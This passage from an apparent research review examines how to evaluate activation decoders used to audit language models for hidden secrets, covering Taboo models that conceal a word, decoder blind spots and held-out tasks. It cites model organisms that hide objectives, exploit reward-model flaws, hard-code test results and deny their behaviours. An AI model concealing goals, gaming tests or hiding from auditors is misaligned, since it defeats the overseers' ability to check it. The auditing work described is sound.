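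Even this split leaves some overlap. Bersia and Gaintseva built the strict training data by adding refusals to the cooperative data, and made the chat-mixed versions by adding ordinary conversations. The four "moon" models therefore share many hints about the moon. A probe might detect traces of those hints, which a "moon" model trained on other hints would lack. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to write new hints for each word and fine-tune the test models on them.

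### How far the transfer test repairs the problem

Bersia and Gaintseva also ran a test that partly resembles a grouped split. They trained a five-word probe on one combination of recipe and prompt type, then tested it on every other combination. Four recipes and four prompt types give 16 combinations, and therefore 240 train-test pairs.

In 192 of these pairs the recipe changes, so all five test models are new to the probe, and the pairs validly test whether it can recognise a word in an unfamiliar model. In the other 48, only the prompt type changes and the models stay the same, so a signature could still produce a high score. Bersia and Gaintseva present the accuracies as heatmaps and describe strong transfer overall, but they don't average the two groups separately. The average over the 192 pairs is the better figure to cite for this result.

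If accuracy is high in those pairs, the probes can't depend entirely on the signatures of individual models, but they may still depend on the shared hints. The transfer test also leaves out the unrelated prompts, where there is most reason to suspect a signature because the secret is irrelevant to the answers. The 98.3% on arithmetic and similar questions therefore remains unexplained.

### Levels of strictness

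Evaluators can separate training and test models to different degrees, and each level removes a different shortcut.

| What is new in the test | What this rules out | What could still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Memorised prompts | Checkpoint signatures |
| Fine-tuned model, with a familiar secret | Looking up the secret by signature | Shared fine-tuning data, a short list of answers |
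| Fine-tuning method | Marks left by one recipe | Habits specific to the original model |
| Model family | Settings that suit only one family | Similar test models in every family |

A method that works on held-out conversations may not work on held-out target models. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for numerical signals that predict which tokens have activations worth describing. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a relevant token above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. On Taboo conversations, the best pair of signals beat the best single signal by 0.053 on held-out conversations. When they chose the pair on three target models and applied it to a fourth, it did worse than the single signal by an average of 0.075. The study tested only four models, and it concerned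 choosing tokens rather than decoding them.

### Applying a decoder to fine-tuned copies

Many decoders, including the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, never train on a fine-tuned model. They therefore can't recognize one by a signature memorized in training, but it is unclear whether they still work after fine-tuning changes the target model's weights.

A decoder trained on the unmodified model often works on Taboo models, which are fine-tuned to keep a word secret. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle for unmodified Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 93% of cases when cooperative models were giving hints. The hints could have revealed the word, but the oracle still recovered it often when the reply was fixed neutral text. It did less well on strict models.

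Torrielli and colleagues applied published autoencoders, unchanged, to twelve Taboo models, made by fine-tuning three copies of each of four original models to hide "moon", "ship" and "snow" respectively. The autoencoders' descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the original model. On text that was identical for all three copies, they named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this result, because the answers differed by model even though the text was the same. These rates are per position, so they are not comparable with a score based on one answer per model.

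Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well the same autoencoders could reconstruct the activations of fine-tuned copies, using the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation, on a scale where 1 is about the typical spread between neutral prompts. The table combines their averages over 20 secret words with Torrielli and colleagues' naming rates for three words.

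| Original model | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts | Positions naming the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 | 19.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 | 25.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 | 14.3% |

Llama has the largest shift, the largest loss of reconstruction quality and the lowest naming rate. The size of the shift explains only part of the loss of quality, because Llama's autoencoder also lost more than the others for the same amount of shift. Among the other three models, better reconstruction doesn't go with more naming. Qwen's reconstructions improved the most, but its autoencoder named the secret less often than either Gemma autoencoder. Reconstruction quality can reveal that a decoder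 no longer suits a model, but it doesn't measure whether the decoder finds the secret.

All these Taboo models are light modifications made with small adapters. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found no significant change for four other light modifications of Qwen2.5-7B, three trained on narrow harmful advice and one on a more conversational tone. However, Qwen2.5-Coder's developers had continued training the original model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and reconstruction became so poor that the autoencoder was unusable. The study did not test the very wide range of fine-tuning between these extremes. An evaluator should therefore report the activation shift of the test models, and an auditor should compare it with the shift of the model under investigation. If the investigated model's shift is much larger, the test score may not apply.

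A decoder's accuracy on held-out target models also depends on the kind of secret they hold. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist. They confirmed that the model had learned these facts, then applied a decoder trained on the data of Pan and colleagues. The decoder scored 0% on all six attributes, and between 0% and 8% when the attributes were real but assigned to people at random. A Taboo word such as "moon" is probably easier to decode because the original model already has a strong representation of it, and fine-tuning only has to make that representation more active. Good results on new Taboo models may therefore not extend to models that have learned new facts.

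### Reading another model family

A decoder can't be moved to another model family unless some part of the system learns to translate between the two models' activations. Even when the activations have the same length, the individual numbers don't represent the same things.

A decoder can perform poorly when it is based on a different model from the one it reads. Li and colleagues trained a decoder based on Ministral-8B directly on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, then asked it for facts such as a country's currency. It scored between 0% and 20% across six kinds of fact, averaging 8%. A Llama decoder reading the same Llama model scored between 41% and 84%, averaging 64%.

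*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results from a different design. A separate adapter for each target model and layer converts activations into inputs for a shared decoder based on Qwen3-4B. The adapter first learns to help the decoder reproduce the original text, and then the adapter and decoder learn to answer questions about it. The answers were scored with BERTScore, which measures how close they are in meaning to the reference answers. On Llama-3.1-8B activations they scored 0.369, compared with 0.379 when Llama was also the decoder. Scores for two Gemma models and Yi-1.5-34B ranged from 0.354 to 0.377. Another version scored 0.346 on Llama activations. Its decoder learned to answer questions from Qwen activations and was then frozen, and only a new adapter was trained for Llama.

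The text-reproduction stage probably explains part of the difference, since removing it lowered the scores. The tests also differ in difficulty, because the shared decoder was tested on the same three kinds of question it had trained on, whereas the facts in the Ministral test were a new task.

Both studies trained their decoders on activations from the model family they tested, so neither held out a family entirely. The shared decoder's questions were also about text the target model had processed. Its results therefore don't show that it could find a secret fine-tuned into a model from another family.

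Each model family needs its own trained decoder or adapter, but an evaluator can still hold out a family when choosing the decoder's settings. The evaluator chooses the data mixture, layers and other settings on one family, then trains a decoder with those settings on the unmodified model from a second family and tests it once on that family's secret-keeping models. This shows whether the method works on a family that wasn't used to develop it.

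### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

A test on new models can still be too easy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves evidence of that subject in activations on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and its original, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. The study covered 33 model organisms, six of them Taboo models.

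An AI agent that received this activation evidence and could ask the models up to five questions identified the broad subject of fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent with fifty questions but no activation evidence identified it for 39%.

A trace of this kind can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even in a model that the decoder was not trained on. A signature that merely identifies a model is useless for such a model, because the decoder must already have learned which secret goes with it. Holding out models therefore stops the decoder from looking up memorized secrets but leaves the trace in place, so the score may still overestimate how well the decoder works on models with less obvious secrets. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which is closer to how developers train ordinary models.

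They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, a model can predict them better by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the trace with its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two. In the third, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing any part of them was disruptive.

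This suggests mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues tried it on models trained to believe false facts, mixing 40,000 documents about the facts with up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding a tenth as much web text as fact documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade was never above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant it had identified only the core topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues did not repeat the mixing experiment on Taboo models.

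Half of Bersia and Gaintseva's Taboo models were trained on equal amounts of Taboo data and ordinary chat. With or without the added chat, the secret was prominent in the vocabulary projection when cooperative models gave hints. This is a good result for an evaluator, who wants the secret to be active when the model uses it and hard to find when it doesn't.

Mixing in chat data doesn't remove the need to group examples by model, however. About 1,000 of the 2,100 examples in each of Bersia and Gaintseva's probe experiments came from chat-mixed models. Even if all of the roughly 35 errors on unrelated prompts were among those examples, the probe's accuracy on them would have been more than 96%.

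When training new test models, the evaluator should add as much ordinary chat as possible without losing the secret, and check that each model still gives good hints. The evaluator should then run the decoder on arithmetic questions as well as hint requests. If the decoder names the secret about equally often on both, it is probably detecting a trace that is always present, and its score is weak evidence about a secret that becomes active only when the model needs it.

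## Training a decoder on the model it will audit

Unlabelled overlap can lower a decoder's score instead of raising it, and has done so in the direct comparisons so far. Such overlap could easily occur in a real audit. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something may have no earlier version known to be clean, so the obvious plan is to train the decoder on the suspect model itself, using ordinary texts and questions. The training activations then contain the secret, but none of the training answers state it.

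### Three kinds of oracle

Bersia and Gaintseva tested this plan with their twenty Taboo models, which between them hide five different words. For each target model, they could compare three kinds of oracle. The clean oracle trained on activations from unmodified Qwen3-8B, other-secret oracles trained on activations from Taboo models with a different word, and the same-secret oracle trained on activations from a Taboo model with the same word. All the oracles started from the weights of unmodified Qwen3-8B and differed only in the source of their training activations.

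The table shows how often each kind named the secret word of cooperative models fine-tuned only on Taboo data. Each figure is an average over the five words, with about 300 recordings per word.

| Target prompt | Clean oracle | Other-secret oracles | Same-secret oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Demand to reveal the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
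| Request for a hint, with a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row contains the study's headline figures. Bersia and Gaintseva describe these as averages over all kinds of prompt, but in their detailed results the figures match hint requests alone. The averages over all five rows are 64%, 35% and 14%. The last row can't reveal a blind spot, because even the clean oracle never found the word there.

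Near-synonyms don't explain the low scores. When a more lenient grader also accepted close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf", the scores on hint requests were 99%, 86% and 51%.

Training an oracle on any Taboo model evidently lowers its scores, whatever the model's secret word. This is clearest for neutral replies, where the other-secret oracles failed almost as badly as the same-secret oracle. Training on the same word lowers scores further. For hint requests, the same-secret oracle scored 36 points below the other-secret oracles. An evaluator who compared only the clean and same-secret oracles would attribute the whole 59-point drop to the word.

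### Whether the loss follows the word or the model

On hint requests, the same-secret oracle did worse than every other-secret oracle for all five words. It trailed the other-secret average by between 33 points (for "book") and 39 points (for "wave"). If an oracle's training word made no difference, this result would be unlikely, because only one of the 120 ways to match five oracles to five words puts every oracle last on its own word.

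Oracles have to be compared on the same word. Bersia and Gaintseva also point out that the "leaf" oracle gives "leaf" a lower probability than it gives most other secrets, but "leaf" is hard for every oracle, including the clean one.

The same-secret oracle in these results reads the model it trained on, so it might instead have a blind spot for that model, regardless of the word. Two further results count against this explanation. In one, Bersia and Gaintseva applied the oracles trained on cooperative models to strict models, which none of the oracles had trained on, and measured how highly the secret word ranked in the oracle's vocabulary near the end of its processing. On hint requests, the same-secret oracle again gave the worst rank for all five words. For "leaf", the rank was about 19,300, compared with 1,700 to 3,800 for the other-secret oracles and 235 for the clean oracle.

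The other result comes from a new model fine-tuned to hide both "leaf" and "moon". Every oracle received the same activations from it, so the target model can't account for differences between them. These are the average probabilities that each oracle gave to the two words on hint requests:

| Oracle | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on the "leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
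| Trained on the "moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The bottom row shows that the "moon" oracle favours "moon" over "leaf", although Bersia and Gaintseva say the opposite. All three oracles favour "moon", the easier word. The blind spot appears in the columns, where each word gets its lowest probability from the oracle trained on that word. The two fine-tuned oracles differ in this direction in all twelve comparisons, which cover two words, three kinds of prompt and two versions of each oracle, so the loss does seem to be specific to the word an oracle was trained on.

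### Evidence from inside the oracle

An oracle might fail because it never detects the secret word, or because it detects the word but doesn't output it. Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the second happens, and they call it anti-reading. They trained linear probes on the oracle's own activations to identify which of five words the target model was hiding. At layer 33 of 36, the probes were right about 93% of the time for each fine-tuned oracle and 94% for the clean oracle, compared with 20% by chance. Only a fifth of the examples involve an oracle's own word, but even if all the probe's errors were on those examples, it would be right on about 65% of them.

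These probes are weaker evidence than they appear. As with the study's other probes, the same target models supply both training and test examples. The probes also average over the tokens of the oracle's written answer, and a wrong answer can still identify the secret. If an oracle always says "tree" when it reads a "leaf" model, a probe can learn to associate "tree" with "leaf".

One sign that this happened is that the probes were already about 98% accurate at layer 4, although Bersia and Gaintseva state that the recorded activations enter the oracle at layer 18. If they do, a probe at layer 4 could only use the text of the answer or the number of placeholders in the prompt. A better probe would read the oracle's activations just before the oracle writes the secret word.

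They also tracked where in the oracle the word loses its rank, using

$$\Delta_\ell = \log_{10}\frac{\text{rank in the fine-tuned oracle at layer } \ell}{\text{rank in the clean oracle at layer } \ell}.$$

A $\Delta$ of zero means no difference, and each additional 1 means a rank ten times worse. The gap is small in the early layers and grows towards the output. On hint requests at layer 33, "leaf" ranks 3rd in the clean oracle and 8,788th in the "leaf" oracle, so $\Delta$ is about 3.5. The growth across layers is compatible with a failure of output, but it doesn't locate the cause very precisely, because language models often don't rank the eventual answer highly until their later layers. There may be little room for an earlier gap.

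The most direct evidence comes from an ablation in which Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adapter's changes from six layers at a time and measured the effect when each same-secret oracle read its own training model. Removing the changes from layers 18–23 made the secret word 1.5 to 3 times as probable. The average probability over the five words rose from 0.23 to 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the clean oracle on a larger sample of hint requests. Removing the changes from the first six layers reduced the probability to nearly zero, and removing them from the last six had little consistent effect.

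The middle layers therefore contribute to the loss. However, the experiment used only 20 recordings per word and did not include the clean oracle or tests on other secrets. Removing these changes might make any oracle more likely to name any secret. The ablation would then not explain why an oracle does worst on its own word.

An auditor can't rely on the oracle's uncertainty to detect the problem. On one neutral reply, the "moon" oracle gave 85% probability to a wrong answer and almost none to "moon". On strict models, the fine-tuned oracles were on average much more certain than the clean oracle but no more accurate.

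### Tests on other behaviours and models

In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues published a test on the forum LessWrong that is closer to an audit where no clean model is available. They built their oracles on fine-tuned models, so both the starting weights and the training activations came from a model with the hidden behaviour. The models were versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, with either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. The seven versions for each behaviour differed in training method but showed the behaviour equally often.

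The researchers trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a clean model. All three described activations from the other models on ordinary prompts, and a separate language model tried to identify the behaviour from the descriptions. The Italian-food oracle was consistently the worst at detecting a preference for Italian food, and the submarine oracle was the worst at detecting the submarine fixation. Each did about as well as the clean oracle on the behaviour it had not trained with. This was true across training methods, so the weakness isn't limited to the model used for training.

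The results were similar when each oracle received the difference between the test model's activations and those of its starting model. That test is less informative because subtracting one Italian-food model's activations from another's may remove much of what the oracle is supposed to find.

They repeated the raw-activation test on Taboo models based on Gemma 2 9B. Each oracle did worst on the model it was built from, and also tended to do worse than the clean oracle on models hiding other words. The oracle's starting weights may be the cause here, because a model trained never to say "moon" might still avoid the word after it becomes an oracle. This can't explain Bersia and Gaintseva's results, since all their oracles started from plain Qwen3-8B. It also doesn't fit the Italian-food result well, because a model that prefers Italian food should be more likely to mention it.

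Shenoy and colleagues found a comparable loss in self-report adapters. They used two behaviours from AuditBench: giving uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. When they added these behaviours to a model after training the adapter, the model described them in 22% and 26% of its responses. They then trained new adapters on models that had the behaviours from the start, and the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the models never described the behaviours.

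The comparison has two weaknesses. The new adapters trained on only two categories of behaviour, and a narrow training set can itself lower scores on AuditBench. They also trained on models with an additional behaviour to report, whereas the test model had only the original one. The adapters still kept some ability to report the original behaviour, which surprised Shenoy and colleagues, who thought an adapter might treat anything present throughout training as normal.

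### Why a constant feature might become background

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they present as speculation. Suppose an activation from the training model is roughly

$$h(x) \approx \mu + q(x) + v(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $v(x)$ is the part specific to text $x$, and $q(x)$ is the part that represents the hidden behaviour. The training answers depend on $v(x)$. If $q(x)$ is present in every example and never helps to produce the right answer, the decoder learns to ignore it. It then continues to ignore it when a question finally asks about the secret.

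A simplified decoder shows why the loss could be specific to one word. Let it give each possible answer word $c$ a score $w_c \cdot h$, then turn the scores into probabilities $p_c$. If the right answer to a training question is a different word, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the score of $c$ on a later activation $h'$ by

$$-\eta\, p_c\,(h \cdot h').$$

When the training model's secret word is "moon", the trace of the secret slightly raises the probability of "moon" on every question. It also makes later activations from "moon" models more similar to the training activations, which increases $h \cdot h'$. Both effects lower the score of "moon" more than the scores of other words. The scores of other words still fall somewhat if all Taboo models share features, such as a general tendency to give hints about a secret. This would explain why other-secret Taboo oracles also do worse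 than clean ones, whereas the Italian-food oracle shows no such drop on submarines.

On this account, the extra loss should be large only if the secret leaves a trace in activations on ordinary text, because the oracles train on those activations. Bersia and Gaintseva's vocabulary projections on unrelated prompts roughly measure this trace. In the table, a lower rank means a stronger trace, and random labels give a rank of about 75,000. The percentages are for hint requests.

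| Target models | Clean | Other-secret | Same-secret | Median rank of secret on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | 94% | 71% | 35% | 734 |
| Cooperative, half ordinary chat | 78% | 73% | 66% | 37,600 |
| Strict, Taboo data only | 44% | 39% | 37% | 50,700 |
| Strict, half ordinary chat (three words) | 48% | 47% | 44% | 41,400 |

The only group with a strong trace is also the only one with a large extra loss for the same word. The gap between the other-secret and same-secret oracles is 36 points in that group, compared with 7, 2 and 2 in the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but there are only four groups, and some details don't fit. In the first group, "book" ranks about 47,000 on unrelated prompts, yet the "book" oracle lost nearly as much on its own word as the others did. The projection may be poor at detecting "book", which ranks only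 965 even on hint requests. The results on neutral replies are harder to explain. For the chat-mixed cooperative models, accuracy fell from 84% with the clean oracle to 33% with other-secret oracles and 15% with the same-secret oracle, despite the weak trace.

Natural language autoencoders may behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from a model whose hidden objective was to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. As the autoencoder trained, its descriptions generally mentioned this objective more often. Auditing agents using the autoencoder could identify the objective without seeing the target model's training data.

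An autoencoder's training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, so it can reward naming a hidden objective if the objective's representation varies between texts. It shouldn't reward naming a feature that never varies, because the reconstructor can learn to add that feature without the description. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the reward model. The experiment didn't include an autoencoder trained on a clean model for comparison, so it shows that training on the suspect model can work, but not whether doing so has drawbacks.

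Training oracles on a mixture of clean and Taboo activations would test the mechanism more directly. The secret would then no longer be constant, although none of the questions would be about it. If constancy causes the blind spot, the blind spot should shrink considerably.

### What to report about the training activations

The detailed evidence comes from five words, one original model and one random seed. The other tests add more models and behaviours, but in all of them researchers implanted the secret, usually by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave a constant trace. The blind spot may be smaller for a secret that becomes active only when relevant, as in the chat-mixed models on hint requests. A trait that affects everything a model does could cause a larger blind spot, and if it emerged during the original training, there may be no clean version of the model to use instead.

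An evaluator should identify which model supplied the decoder's starting weights and which supplied its training activations. These were the same model in Fornasiere and colleagues' study but different models for most of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles. For each test secret, the evaluator should state whether either model already had it and whether it was named in any training answer. The evaluator should also report scores for clean, other-secret and same-secret decoders separately for each kind of target prompt, because an average would hide the sharp drop in scores on neutral replies.

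If a clean earlier version exists and the suspect model's activations haven't shifted far from it, the auditor should train on the clean version. Otherwise the relevant score comes from a decoder trained on a model with the same secret, and Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that future studies report it. The choice of training model greatly affects how much a negative result means. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular secret, and the decoder never reports a secret that isn't there. If the decoder detects 94% of such secrets, a negative result lowers the probability to about 6%. If it detects only 35%, the probability is still about 39% after a negative result.

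## Holding out whole tasks

The splits described so far change the secret or the target model but keep the task the same. An auditor often can't say in advance what kind of thing a model is hiding, so the decoder may have to answer questions unlike any in its training. To estimate how well it will answer them, an evaluator has to hold whole tasks out of training and decide how different a task must be to count as new.

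### Degrees of novelty

The smallest change is a new dataset for a question the decoder was trained on. An evaluator might train a decoder to judge whether film reviews are positive, then test it on restaurant reviews. A bigger change is a new kind of question, such as which language a text is in when the training questions covered only sentiment and tense. In both cases the target prompt contains the answer, so the decoder can find it through text inversion alone.

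A held-out task differs most from the training tasks when it requires a new kind of information. Most activation oracles are trained on data about the text that the target model is processing, but a Taboo word, for example, is stored in the target model's weights and absent from the prompt.

A test can be new in some of these respects but not others, so a single label such as "out of distribution" doesn't describe it well.

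### Seven training datasets and seven held-out ones

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on seven classification datasets and tested them on seven others. All fourteen pair short texts with yes/no questions. The table matches each held-out dataset with the training dataset that most resembles it.

| Held-out dataset | Example question | Closest training dataset | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
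| Historical figures | "Is this person a male?" | Gender | "Am I reading about a male person here?" |
| Trump headlines | "Is this headline about Donald Trump?" | Named entities | "Does this text mention London?" |
| Obama headlines | "Is this headline about Barack Obama?" | Named entities | As above |
| China headlines | "Is this headline about China?" | Named entities | As above |
| Singular or plural | "Is this sentence referring to one individual?" | Verb tense | "Is this statement in the present tense?" |
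| News topics | "Is this article about Sports?" | None close | |
| Language | "Is this text written in English?" | None close | |

Four of the seven held-out datasets come from a new source, a single earlier study, but their questions are familiar. The gender data includes a sentence about the writer Max Landis that contains no pronoun, so the oracle already has to work out a person's gender from a name and some facts. The historical test supplies only a name, such as "Margaret of Clisson". In the published examples from the three headline datasets, the headline contains the name in the question, so an oracle that can tell whether a text mentions London has already learned most of what it needs.

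The singular/plural dataset is partly related to the tense dataset, since both test grammar and a verb form such as "are dancing" shows number as well as tense. None of the training questions are closely related to news topics or languages, but context prediction probably helps with both, since it is hard to predict neighbouring words without knowing a text's subject and language.

The other four training datasets have no counterpart in the test. They cover sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and (in two datasets) whether a statement is true.

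An average over the seven held-out datasets therefore depends mostly on familiar questions. An oracle that scored 95% on the four close relatives and 75% on the other three would average 86%, which is 11 points above its accuracy on new questions. Reporting each dataset separately avoids this.

### Results on new questions and new text

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same recipe to train an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B. On the three held-out datasets with no close relative in the training data, they report accuracies of 92.5% for language, 85.3% for news topics and 84.1% for singular or plural. Random guessing would score 50%, so $r$ is about 85%, 71% and 68%. The oracle scored between 80% and 99% on the datasets it trained on.

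This is good evidence that an oracle can answer a new kind of question about the target model's input text. It doesn't show that holding out the task had no effect on the oracle's score, because tasks differ in difficulty. Recognising Dutch is probably easier than judging whether one sentence follows from another, so an oracle could score higher on language identification than on a training task and still do worse than if it had trained on language identification.

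A decoder can also score low on a new yes/no question for reasons unrelated to how well it reads activations. Bauer and colleagues tested the 2025 oracle on whether a model was being sycophantic, and it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. When the researchers compared how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes" in different cases, its AUROC was 0.83, which means it could distinguish sycophantic cases fairly well but had the wrong threshold for answering "Yes".

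New text can be easier or harder than familiar text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran three question-answering decoders, including an activation oracle, on text from six sources such as Wikipedia, news and chat logs. They then tested the decoders on two new kinds of text, harmful requests and one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the decoders received only its activation at the last token.

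On text from the familiar sources, the decoders scored between 0.38 and 0.45 out of 1 on questions about the gist. On harmful requests, they scored between 0.54 and 0.66 for identifying what the user wanted. The harmful requests were apparently easier, although the questions and the grading model also changed. The chat logs may include harmful requests, in which case this kind of text was not entirely new to the decoders.

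On the clinical summaries, the decoders named the patient correctly in 1% to 9% of cases and invented a name in 87% to 99%. But they gave the right sex in at least 99% of cases, compared with 70% for a model that answered without any information about the patient. The decoders may have failed on names because they handle medical text poorly, or because the last activation doesn't contain the name.

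Zhao and colleagues' training corpus also includes AG News, the source of the held-out news-topic questions in the original oracle study. AG News therefore can't be used to test decoders trained on that corpus on a new task.

### Results on information stored in the weights

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used their oracle on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The oracle described how each fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original model's on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and an AI agent used these descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. The oracle had never trained on fine-tuned models or on differences between activations.

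The oracle's average grades out of 5 were 4.73 for risky financial advice, 2.80 for extreme sports and 2.00 for bad medical advice. An agent that could ask the models up to five questions, but had no information about activations, got 1.93, 1.60 and 1.87. All three tests are equally far from the oracle's training, so that distance doesn't explain why its grades range from nearly full marks to little better than the agent's.

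Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on three kinds of secret, and each test is unfamiliar in a different way:

| Secret | Where the answer is | Closest training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | Weights | Gender of a person in a text | 97% |
| A hidden instruction | Target prompt, in encoded form | Contents of a system prompt | 59% |
| A Taboo word | Weights | None close | 21% |

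The gender test shows why the question and the location of the answer have to be considered separately. The model learned the user's gender in fine-tuning and the prompt doesn't reveal it, so the information is of a new kind. But the question is familiar, and guessing between its two possible answers would score about 50%. Training on gender questions was not essential, since an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts reached 91% with its best learning rate. That result is fragile, because the same oracle reached only 65% with the next-best rate.

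Taboo is the strictest of the three tests because both the question and the kind of information are new. The full oracle scored 21% using activations from the whole target prompt, while the best earlier white-box method, meaning one that uses the model's internals, scored 4%. This is evidence of transfer to a new task, but the size of the gain depends heavily on details of the test. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply, a difference as large as the one between the earlier method and the full oracle.

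Other Taboo scores vary even more. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% for single answers. Bersia and Gaintseva's clean oracle, built with the original recipe for Qwen3-8B, named the word 74% of the time when the prompt required it to. None of these oracles had trained on Taboo, so the differences must come from the target models, the prompts and the training recipes. The 21% comes from one set of Gemma models and doesn't establish the usual accuracy on a new task. For facts about invented people, which are also stored in the weights, the original study's open-model oracles reached only about 14%.

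### From hidden topics to news stories

One of the two clearest drops in performance in the literature comes from self-report adapters. Goel and colleagues trained their main adapter to name a topic hidden behind a trigger phrase. They also fine-tuned 8,860 models, each on 100 news stories about a single event, such as a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver. The task was to recover the event's headline from the fine-tuned model, though the stories never stated it in one sentence.

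The researchers trained a second adapter on most of the news models, then tested both adapters on both tasks. These are the average grades out of 5 for Qwen3-4B, where 1 is the lowest possible:

| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The topic adapter's average grade falls from 4.76 to 1.25, so at least 75 of its 100 headlines must have received the lowest grade. The news adapter does no better on hidden topics than a model without an adapter. The pattern is the same with Gemma3-4B, where the topic adapter's average falls from 4.82 to 1.08.

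Smaller changes had little effect. When Goel and colleagues hid the topics behind an invisible character instead of a numerical code, the topic adapter still scored 4.66, or 4.58 when the character appeared at a random place in the prompt. The score of 4.76 is therefore a fair estimate for new topics hidden in similar ways, but a very poor one for other kinds of fine-tuning.

The scores fell partly because the news task is harder. Even the adapter trained on news scored 0.54 points lower on its own task than the topic adapter did on hidden topics, despite having nearly twice as many training models. The form of the answer also contributed, because the topic adapter was still answering "What topic were you trained on?" and another model turned its reply into a headline. A correct reply of "dragon boat racing" would leave out Vancouver and the festival, so it couldn't earn full marks.

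Neither explanation seems enough to account for the 3.51-point fall. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training set. The adapter may also depend on the fan persona that all the hidden-topic models share. It could succeed by partly activating that persona and naming its topic, but a model trained to write news stories has no such persona.

### From training categories to AuditBench

The other clear drop in scores is from Shenoy and colleagues' training categories to AuditBench. The table shows how the scores of their Qwen3-14B adapters changed with the number of training categories.

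| Categories in training | New behaviours from the study's own categories | AuditBench behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.5% | 1.9% |
| Five | Not stated | 10.0% |
| Seven | 64.4% | About 10% |

Going from one category to seven tripled the score on the study's own categories. The AuditBench score rose about fivefold but stopped improving after five categories, and the gap between the two scores grew from about 19 points to 54. An evaluator who looked only at the study's own categories would conclude that adding categories was still making the adapter much more general.

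Shenoy and colleagues suggest that varied training forces the adapter to learn a more general representation of behaviour. The rise from 20.5% to 64.4% may have a simpler cause, which is that the adapter has trained on more of the test categories. If the test behaviours always come from all seven categories, and an adapter scores 64.4% on any category it has trained on, then an adapter trained on one category needs only about 13% on the other six to average 20.5%. Under these assumptions, familiarity with the test categories explains most of the rise, and the score on an unfamiliar category is close to the AuditBench score. The calculation is rough because some categories are probably much harder than others.

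The fall on AuditBench can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because a model trained to deny a behaviour might be harder to read even for an adapter trained on that exact behaviour. The 10% is also partly a limit of the smaller model, since the Llama-3.3-70B adapters, which had likewise trained on seven of the study's categories, averaged 25.6% and 40.5% on harmful AuditBench behaviours.

An AI agent that used the best adapter for the Llama model and could make ten guesses identified the behaviour in 59% of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The 59% isn't comparable with the 10%, which is a rate for single responses.

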